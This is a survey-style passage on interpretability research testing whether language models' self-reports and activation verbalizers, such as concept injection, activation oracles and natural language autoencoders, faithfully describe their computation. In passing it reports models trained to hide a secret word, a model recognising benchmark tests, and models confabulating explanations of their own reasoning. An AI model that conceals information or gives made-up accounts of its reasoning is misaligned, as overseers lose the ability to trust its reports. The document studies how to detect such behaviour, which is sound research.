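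The main test used directions that encode which option the cue names. These directions were easy to find, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97 on new questions. Eftekharizadeh erased the relevant direction at the last token before the answer, then measured how far the predictions for the first word of the explanation moved. A score of 1 means they moved as far as they would if the cue had named another wrong option, and 0 means they did not move that way.

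Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B gave a score of 0.0028, the largest in the study. This is only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but it was clearly above zero and larger than the effect of erasing a random direction drawn to match the usual spread of the model's activations. A researcher who ran only the random-direction control could have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

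A stricter control scrambled the labels. To find the original direction, the fitting procedure compares activations from prompts that name different options, such as B and D. For the control, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the option labels separately for each question and fitted a new direction to the same activations. The new direction shouldn't represent which option the cue named, but it can still pick up anything else that the fitting procedure finds in those activations. The comparison is

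share without the cue's identity = effect of scrambled direction ÷ effect of real direction

The scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result therefore failed a test that Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance, which required the upper end of the confidence interval for this share to be below 50%. The scrambled control is similar to Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes, but it tests whether changing a direction has a specific effect rather than whether a probe can read it. The control is imperfect because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares, but it still makes the original result weak evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

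The evidence from the Qwen models was even weaker. Erasing the direction had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the direction's value had a detectable effect, but it was about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue and did not satisfy the same rule.

One result passed, in Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested after the other three models. The intervention replaced the direction's value with the value it would have had under the other cue. The score was 0.00047, which exceeded both controls in all three repetitions. But the replacement changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, and a larger change can have a larger effect regardless of what it represents. When Eftekharizadeh erased the direction instead, the changes were similar in size and the effect was indistinguishable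 from zero.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanations' use of the cue is "not established", so they may still use it. The tests covered only a few routes through the network, and the main test changed a single direction at a single token. The model could use information spread over several tokens or stored in a form that these tests can't isolate. The cue was also still in the prompt when the model wrote its explanation, so the model could have attended to it directly, bypassing the edited activation.

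Even a clear positive result would have left some ambiguity. Eftekharizadeh kept the answer at X while changing the option that the cue named, so the cue no longer agreed with the answer. That disagreement, rather than the identity of the option, could cause an effect. This ambiguity doesn't make the written explanations more informative, since a user reading them would almost never learn that the supposed expert had changed the answer.

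### Noticing an injected concept

Some self-reports do depend on the state they describe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by adding a vector for a concept to a model's residual stream while the model answered a prompt asking whether it detected an injected thought. To make the vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

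At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. The vectors also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which makes a general bias towards agreement unlikely.

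Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and also grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may be repeating what it learned in training. Similarly, a model that adds by carrying and correctly reports this might have given the same report if it had used another method.

Detecting an injection is also easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect something unusual but could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the models answered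 as trained assistants, which suggests that the ability comes largely from the training that follows the initial training on text prediction.

These results support a limited kind of self-knowledge, but the evidence is disputed. Eftekharizadeh describes work by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel in which earlier positive results on introspection did not hold up against input-only baselines and controls with changed labels. Concept injection also puts a model into a state it never encounters in training, so success there may not carry over to ordinary questions about its reasoning.

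In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as its own if the experimenter had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the reply. Its answer about intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, but when it accepted the word, it made up a reason for having thought of bread.

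All of these experiments concern the presence of a concept, such as bread or betrayal. A comparable test for an operation would switch the model from one method of adding to another without changing the answer, then check whether its description of the method changed. A model that always identified injected concepts could still fail this test, because it could recognise the concept of addition without being able to describe how it adds.

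### Predicting an answer or a rule

Self-prediction offers a different kind of evidence. Lindsey describes a study by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour, which the researchers took as a sign of privileged access.

Song and colleagues (2025) disagreed. They found that a model predicts another model better when the two are more alike, and a model is most like itself. After accounting for this similarity, they found no additional advantage for self-prediction. Lindsey accepts that a model has a special advantage in using its own learned concepts, but doesn't think the results show that it is aware of how it processes information.

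The disagreement matters less for labelling operations, because a model can predict its answer without knowing its method. Haiku could add 36 and 59 again to predict that it would answer 95. Laine and colleagues tested knowledge of the method more directly by asking models which of two equally applicable rules they would use. According to Lindsey's review, every model they tested did only slightly better than chance.

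The most relevant positive result in that review comes from Plunkett and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. A model choosing between flats, for example, might give a lot of weight to price and little to size. The models could then report their weights fairly accurately without seeing the choices they had made.

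This is evidence that a model can have information about its own decisions that it didn't read in a description of itself. But the attribute weights specify which option the model should choose, and many procedures could produce the same choices. The model might calculate a total for each option, or compare the options one attribute at a time and add up the differences. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported part of the function they had learned, but not the steps that computed it.

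### What a model is ready to say

A model may also be able to put only some of its internal activity into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for finding the part it can. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. Before the unembedding step, it multiplies an intermediate activation h by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer at the same token and later ones:

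J = average of ∂(final-layer activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

word scores = softmax(W_U × norm(J × h))

The average covers a thousand prompts. W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A word ranks highly if, across many contexts, activations like h tend to make the model output it now or later. Averaging helps separate a general tendency to output a word from a use specific to one prompt.

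Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word directions the J-space. They report that models can describe what it contains, change it when instructed and use it in reasoning. Most of a model's features lie outside it. A model can still write fluently when its J-space is suppressed, but it struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares activity outside the J-space to the brain circuits that adjust your posture while you read. Haiku's estimate of the sum and its memorised last digits may also lie outside the J-space. If so, the model may have no ready way to describe them, and would give the familiar account of carrying instead. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a model can add reliably and still describe its method wrongly.

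The J-lens can sometimes produce words that look like labels for operations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to count to five and introspect deeply, the readout included "counting", "halfway" and "done". But the basic lens returns one token at a time, which is too little to specify a procedure such as adding the ones digits and carrying the result. "Counting" could also come from the instruction to count, just as a probe for addition can end up detecting the plus sign. "Halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the output, so they are better evidence that the model was tracking its progress, though they don't describe how it gets from one number to the next.

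## Models trained to describe activations

Unlike the J-lens, an activation verbalizer writes whole sentences, which can describe operations such as carrying a digit or combining an estimate with a memorised fact. How far to trust those sentences depends on what the verbalizer learned to do. Researchers have trained verbalizers in several ways, but none of these methods uses the correct name of an algorithm as a training signal.

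### Inserting an activation into a prompt

The first verbalizers had no special training. SelfIE and Patchscopes, two methods from 2024, insert an activation into a prompt where the model would normally process a word. Li and colleagues used SelfIE as a baseline in their study of self-explanation. They prompt the model for the meaning of a word but replace that word's embedding with the activation, and the model completes the definition.

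A model's first layers normally receive word embeddings, which are a different kind of vector from a later layer's activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such activations to an untrained copy of a model, it wrote nonsense. SelfIE's results also depend on the length of the inserted vector, so Li and colleagues tried five lengths, from 1 to 50 times the original, and counted only the best description.

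The wording of the prompt also affects the output. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), researchers averaged a small model's activations over a scientific document and inserted the average into a new prompt. The model replied that the document was empty when the prompt asked for its topic. When the prompt instead introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the outputs were weakly related to the original topic, but 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition.

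When researchers insert an activation into a prompt and ask the model what it represents, nothing rewards the model for a true description, because it only continues the prompt in a plausible way. If they inserted the activation for 36 + 59 and asked which method of addition it represented, the model would be likely to answer "carrying the one" whatever the activation contained.

### Questions with known answers

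Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model to answer questions about activations. Their method works like this:

1. Put an instruction in front of a conversation, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate.
2. Have GPT write questions and answers about the instruction.
3. Run the target model on the prompt and save its activations.
4. Give a copy of the target those activations and one of the questions, and train it to produce GPT's answer.

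The published version of *LatentQA* describes this data as pseudo-labelled. The answers come from the instruction, not from an analysis of the activation. This way of labelling is reasonable for a tone of voice, since a model that talks like a pirate probably represents the instruction somewhere, but it would work badly for operations. If the instruction were "Add by carrying the one", GPT would write that the model adds by carrying, and training would reward that answer even if the model ignored the instruction and estimated the sum.

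It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond the training questions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this as an open problem. The *Doc2LoRA* researchers could not reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model, but other researchers have since trained working models on the same data.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used much more varied training data. The prompt for an activation oracle contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the target's activation v to the vector h that the oracle has computed at the placeholder:

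h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. The added vector always has the same length as h, so nobody has to search for the right scale, as with SelfIE.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about one million examples, with activations from a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the target's layers. The examples were of three kinds:

- Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions.
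- Yes-or-no questions made from seven existing datasets, for example whether a statement is true.
- Pieces of text. The oracle gets the activations for up to 20 tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them.

The last task needs no written answers, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. It also seems to teach the oracle something the other two tasks don't. Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples and found that an oracle trained with 60% of them from this task did better on most tests than one trained only on the other two tasks.

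The main tests used models trained to hide something. In one test, the target model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Across four tests of this general kind, oracles did at least as well as every earlier method that uses the model's internal activity. In three of the four, they also matched or beat methods that use only the model's output.

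These results help answer the objection that a verbalizer only recovers the text in the target's prompt. To test that objection more directly, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models were correct about 14% of the time on facts such as the person's favourite food, compared with about 5% for untrained models. The accuracy is low, but the facts were in the target's weights and not in the prompt, so the oracles must have recovered more than the prompt's text.

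None of the training questions are about how the target computed something. The rewarded answers are facts about an instruction, a category or some nearby words. An oracle will still answer a question about method, since it has no training in expressing uncertainty. It could read from the activation that the prompt contains a sum and then give the method that people usually describe. The question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted the scores of oracles they trained by about 10%.

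### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic describes an NLA as a round trip, from an activation to text and back to an activation. Let h be an activation from layer l of the target, rescaled to length 1. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, receives h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor starts as the first l layers of another copy. It reads z, and a learned linear step converts its final state into a rebuilt activation ĥ. Training both parts reduces the loss

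L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression, in which each training step moves its output a little closer to h. The verbalizer produces words rather than numbers, so it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Its reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that give better reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measure the reconstruction error on a logarithmic scale.

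The reward would be just as high for a private code as for English. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many passages, and the verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, while the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. During reinforcement learning, they also apply a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the text readable. These measures seem to work. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French makes reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on their meaning.

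The warm start also teaches the verbalizer a style of description. The prompt asked Opus which features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. Opus saw only the passage, so its answers were guesses about another model's processing. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They also report that the style of Opus's summaries persists through the rest of training. A description can therefore sound like a report of a process because Opus's guesses were written that way.

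They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be for the average guess. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes more training than the last.

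A high FVE is weak evidence that a description names the right operation. The reconstructor starts with the same layers that produced the activation. If the description contains "36 + 59 =", the reconstructor may run the sum through those layers and produce a similar activation, including traces of whatever method they use. The verbalizer could therefore earn a high reward by stating the problem and leaving out the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that descriptions sometimes quote the prompt word for word, although they are too short to copy a long prompt in full. The details of a method might also account for so little of the variation in h that an NLA could miss them and still reach an FVE of 0.8.

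The developers' main results are about what a model represents, not how it computes. On five tests with known answers, such as inferring facts about a user, descriptions became more informative as training continued, though some gains were small. According to Anthropic, on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, descriptions of Claude's activations also showed signs that it recognised a test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that NLAs can't currently give insight into the algorithms a model implements.

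### A planned rhyme and a stored answer

Two of their case studies nevertheless come close to naming a process. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and usually ends the second with "rabbit". NLA descriptions of activations at the line break already mention a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme before writing the second line. Lindsey and colleagues earlier found similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

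To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations. The difference between these two activations, Δ, gave them a direction to add at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At high enough strengths the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the outputs were odd. Replacing the activation completely, instead of adding Δ, had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

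This is reasonable evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but Δ might make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a formula in the prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

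Even if the description "plans to end with *rabbit*" is correct, it gives the result of a choice without explaining how the model searched for a rhyme or why it selected "rabbit" over "habit".

The other case is the audit in which Opus 4.6 reported 491 even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model worked out 491 before using the tool, stored the answer and then read it back. The attribution graph supports this sequence.

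"Reuses a stored answer" is probably the closest thing to a correct operation label that an NLA has helped produce. The researchers had to assemble it themselves from descriptions at several tokens, because each description covers only one activation. The label also leaves out how the model reached 491.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Li and colleagues, whose study first appeared in November 2025 and in revised form in 2026, used existing interpretability tools to supply the right answers. They kept a target model fixed and fine-tuned a separate explainer, often a copy of the target, to answer three kinds of question:

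- Which inputs activate a given direction? The right answer is an existing label for a sparse autoencoder feature.
- How would a given patch change the output? For example, the explainer might have to predict what happens to "Paris is the capital of" when an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the original.
- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "The answer is B"?

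For each question q with right answer E, training reduces

loss = −log p(E | q)

which rewards the explainer for making the tool's answer more probable. For feature labels, that means agreeing with an outside model that is sometimes wrong. The other two signals are better, because they are results of real interventions on the target or its prompt. But a correct prediction that a patch changes "France" to "Italy" doesn't name the operation that produced either answer.

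The table shows how often the explainer's whole answer was right for patches and removed hints.

| Target | Explainer | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Training matters, since untrained Qwen3-8B got only 5.0% and 8.9% right about itself. Each target's own copy also did better than the other model. Li and colleagues take this as support for their privileged access hypothesis.

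A copy of the target has an easier way to get many of these answers right, without knowing how the target uses hints. To predict what the target would answer without the hint, the copy can ignore the hint and answer the question itself, since it would mostly give the same answers as the target.

Explainers may also predict the effects of patching without relying much on the activation. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without giving it the patched activation, it still got 59.9% right, more than Llama got with the activation. They had chosen the examples so that about half of the patches left the output unchanged. For those, the explainer only has to recognise that nothing changes and give the target model's usual answer. The activation added about four percentage points for each model, so most of the accuracy came from elsewhere.

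### Privileged access or similarity?

Li and colleagues tried more explainers on the feature questions, so these allow a better comparison. After training on features of Llama-3.1-8B, each explainer also had to describe whole activations, which it had not seen in training. The score is the correlation between the activity a simulator predicts from the description and the real activity, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the researchers' measure of how closely the explainer's own activations match the target's on the same text.

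| Explainer | Score on whole activations | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 49.7 | Same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned beforehand | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 12.6 | Not reported |

Llama scored 49.7 on itself, compared with 21.1 for Qwen. This gap is weaker evidence of privileged access than it appears, because Llama-3-8B, a different model with the same design and similar training, scored almost the same as the target. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5% on its own features, while its instruction-trained relative scored 57.1% on them, which contradicts a literal reading of the hypothesis. Li and colleagues suggest that instruction training gave the relative extra abilities that outweighed its slightly different activations.

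The results for Llama-3.1-70B suggest even more clearly that similarity matters. Its activations are twice as long as the target's, so it needs a learned conversion to read the target's activations. It scored 12.6 with a conversion that started from random numbers, and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the conversion to map the target's activations close to Llama-3.1-70B's own activations for the same text. The explainer was the same in both cases, and only the format of the activations it received had improved.

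Similarity therefore seems the better explanation for most of the advantage on feature questions. Li and colleagues largely agree, since they propose that similar activations predict good explanations, but they still describe the result as privileged access. Privileged access means an advantage over another model given the same evidence, and Qwen receives the same activation as Llama but in a format it has to learn to read. If a good enough conversion let Qwen match Llama, Llama's advantage would come from familiarity with the format. No conversion has yet done so, and some privileged access may remain. Song and colleagues raised much the same objection to earlier work on self-prediction.

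The cause of the advantage matters less to an engineer who wants feature descriptions. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the test, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. On whole activations, untrained SelfIE scored 43.3 with its five attempts, well above trained Qwen and not far below trained Llama, so training adds less there than one might expect.

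An explainer model can describe an activation accurately without identifying its role. When Li and colleagues gave the explainer the wrong layer for a feature, about three quarters of the tokens in its descriptions stayed the same. A description that hardly depends on the layer is unlikely to distinguish a feature that detects a number from one that helps add it.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

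Self-reports can also improve with training when the model receives no activations as input. The study of decision weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, is the clearest example. The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and preferred the option with the higher total

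w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

where the o's are the option's attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, on a common scale. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights that the models actually used from 50 new choices per character, and asked for the weights in separate conversations.

The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about flats can't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result they cite for people, about 0.80.

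In this training, a report counted as correct if it gave the weights that the researchers had assigned, not those that the model ended up using. The two were close, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. Plunkett and colleagues chose this target so that the training couldn't succeed just by teaching the models to report where they deviated from the assigned weights. Even so, the training rewards a model for stating what it was supposed to learn.

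The training also improved reports about new characters, for whom the models had learned no special weights. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because researchers mostly want models to report things that no experimenter trained into them. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what a character would want could guide both the choices and the reports. Training a second model to predict the same weights would help distinguish self-knowledge from common sense.

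Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning the choices might also have taught the models to give matching reports without inspecting how they choose. To train models in the same way to report procedures rather than weights, researchers would need many examples where they already knew which procedure the model had used. Circuit studies have established very few of these.

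## Whether the descriptions match the computation

Researchers know few of the procedures that models use, so they have little to check a verbalizer's descriptions against. One test is to give a model a problem that takes several steps, make it answer without writing any of them, and see whether the description includes something like those steps.

### Competition problems without written steps

Researchers did this in 2026 with about 600 competition problems for US middle-school students and 300 for Hungarian high-school students. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open models with published NLAs. Each prompt gave ten example problems with answers, then stated the new problem five times, and the model had to answer immediately. The NLA described the activation at the last token before the answer, taken from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

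The best descriptions closely resemble a record of a calculation. When asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma correctly answered 2. The description contained the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), the intermediate value 14/7 and 2, along with an irrelevant 1.5. The formula, 14/7 and 2 appeared again when the researchers changed the examples in the prompt, so they probably weren't random.

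Each description's grade was the median of grades from five copies of Claude Opus 4.7. A description got some credit for its method if any part of it mentioned a possible way to solve the problem. It got more if a reader could tell with reasonable confidence that the model had used that method, and full credit only if it spelled out every step. The graders also judged whether the description showed reasoning that led to the model's answer. They had no record of the actual computation, so a good grade means only that the method is plausible for that problem and answer.

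Gemma solved 15% of the problems this way and Llama solved 18%. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45.

| The description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
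| Shows fairly coherent reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions for Qwen2.5 were much worse. Even for the two larger models, the descriptions usually contained only a hint of a method among several irrelevant numbers.

The gap between right and wrong answers is worrying because a verbalizer that reports the computation should be able to report a faulty one too. If it instead guesses the problem and the answer, then makes up a solution, it would do better on right answers, because it is easier to invent a route to them. But many of the wrong answers were probably guesses with little reasoning behind them, which could also explain the gap. The NLA may also read the activation from too early a layer. A probe could predict the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time from the last layer, but at the NLA's layer it did no better than always guessing "1". The researchers had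 little data for training that probe, so this is only weak evidence.

One description seemed to explain a wrong answer. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma said 561 instead of 6. The description referred to Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. The researchers edited the description to refer to powers of two, turned both versions into activations, and steered Gemma along the difference between them. Gemma then answered 6.

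That is weak evidence, because unrelated edits worked almost as often. Across 65 problems with promising descriptions, steering with the problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to correct a wrong answer. Opus 4.7 also guessed the Carmichael mistake from the problem and Gemma's answer, without seeing the description. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set, only two came with descriptions that gave graders reasonable confidence about the mistake.

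The NLAs may be too imprecise to capture a method. One problem asks how many cans of soup a dollar buys at 24 cents a can, and the description for Gemma referred to dividing a dollar by 25 cents. The researchers varied the price and compared each activation with the NLA's reconstruction and with the average activation over all the prices. For all three models, the average was closer to the activation than the reconstruction was, so the FVE on these variants was below zero. Gemma's NLA registered changes in the price, but not accurately. Activations might differ even less between two methods of solving the same problem than between two prices.

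### Seven times twenty-four

Multiplication allows a closer look, because Qwen2.5-7B writes the digits of a product one at a time. A researcher had an NLA describe the layer-20 activation behind each digit of 7 × 24 = 168. The descriptions mentioned other calculations:

| Digit Qwen wrote | Calculation in the description |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 |

Each result has the right digit in the right place. The first digit of 108 is 1, the second digit of 16 is 6, and the third digit of 168 is 8. Across the problems tested, the digits matched in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% when the researcher shuffled the descriptions. Even so, the descriptions don't amount to a working method in which Qwen finds each digit by recalling a different product, because the results they gave for these other products were rarely correct.

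The verbalizer might also be doing the multiplication itself. As a copy of Qwen, it can multiply small numbers, and the reconstructor could learn to reverse that extra work. Of 137 cases in which Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the description contained the same wrong digit in 88 and the correct digit in one. A verbalizer that read the problem and solved it correctly would mostly have given the correct digit. But the verbalizer could still have done the multiplication and made the same mistakes as Qwen, since the two models are so similar.

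Further experiments suggest that the verbalizer does some of the computation itself. A linear probe at layer 20 identified Qwen's next digit only 50.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the descriptions, although the digit was among the probe's top three predictions in 90% of cases. When other researchers patched in activations from different products, patching at layer 20 rarely changed the answer, but the effect grew over layers 22 to 24. Qwen's activations at layer 20 therefore seem to contain partial information about the digit, which the verbalizer turns into a definite answer.

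Replacing every 6 with a 7 in the descriptions and patching in the activation rebuilt from the edited text made Qwen write 7 in only about 5% of cases. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the activation contains information about the next digit, but not the claim that Qwen multiplies by solving easier problems.

### What the prompt already gives away

A verbalizer can describe a computation without access to it if it can infer what the prompt said. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much verbalizers depend on such inference. "Privileged" here means available from a model's activations but not from prompting the model.

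They tested Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data, using questions such as what a country's currency is. For comparison, they gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that saw the original text but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained verbalizer and the text-only copy both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the text-only copy averaged 68%, the trained verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%. The researchers also trained a model to rebuild the prompt from a full layer of activations. Answering from the rebuilt prompt worked about as well as the trained verbalizer on most tasks.

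Both models have learned the same facts about currencies, so a good text-only score doesn't show that the verbalizer makes no use of what the target has learned. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained a target model on invented facts about invented people. Neither verbalizer recovered any of those facts. They then trained the verbalizer on the facts, but not the target. The trained verbalizer gave the invented answers for 12% to 45% of the questions, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could account for the lower scores, but the higher ones suggest that the answers came from the verbalizer's own training.

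Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better on this kind of test, so the objection doesn't hold for every verbalizer and every fact. The objection is much harder to answer for arithmetic, because the prompt contains the whole problem. If a model given only the text also produces the description "carries the one", then the verbalizer's description gives no evidence about the computation.

An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave convincing answers of this kind. The researchers who ran the competition problems also tested this oracle on them by asking what the model was computing. When given activations from the problem text, the oracle reliably wrote clear solutions with the right answer, and it did so about as often when Qwen3 itself had got the problem badly wrong.

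Without those activations, the oracle sometimes solved a different problem. One question asks for the smallest number of teams that 128 students can form if no team has more than eight members. Qwen3 correctly answered 16. The oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and gave 4 as the result. On another problem, about handcuffing an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, the oracle described pairing eight people into four couples:

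8! / (2⁴ × 4!) = 105

The formula is valid and the answer matches Qwen3's. But the oracle would probably have produced the same formula if Qwen3 had retrieved 105 from memory or reached it some other way.

### How much of a description is made up

Researchers can check a description's claims about the target's text against the text itself, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for the NLA they trained on Claude Opus 4.6. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about other details. "The model is doing arithmetic" is close to a claim about theme, while "the model is carrying a one" is a claim about a detail.

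Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce the share of false claims, but the share stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied three smaller open models, using a language model to split each description into claims and check them against the source text. Unsupported claims and writing defects became more common in all three models as reconstruction improved during training.

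Another test covered four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were not supported by the source text. In one case with an NLA for Qwen, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names, all invented.

The same descriptions were still useful. A model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can be useful even when most of its details are false. For example, a reader can still tell from the invented names that the text is about someone's real name and that a name is about to end.

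Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the source text neither states nor implies it, so even a correct statement that the model had looked up the last digit of a sum would count as unsupported. These figures therefore don't measure how often a description is wrong about the computation.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

NLA training can tolerate so many false claims because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined description in which a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose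 might make little difference.

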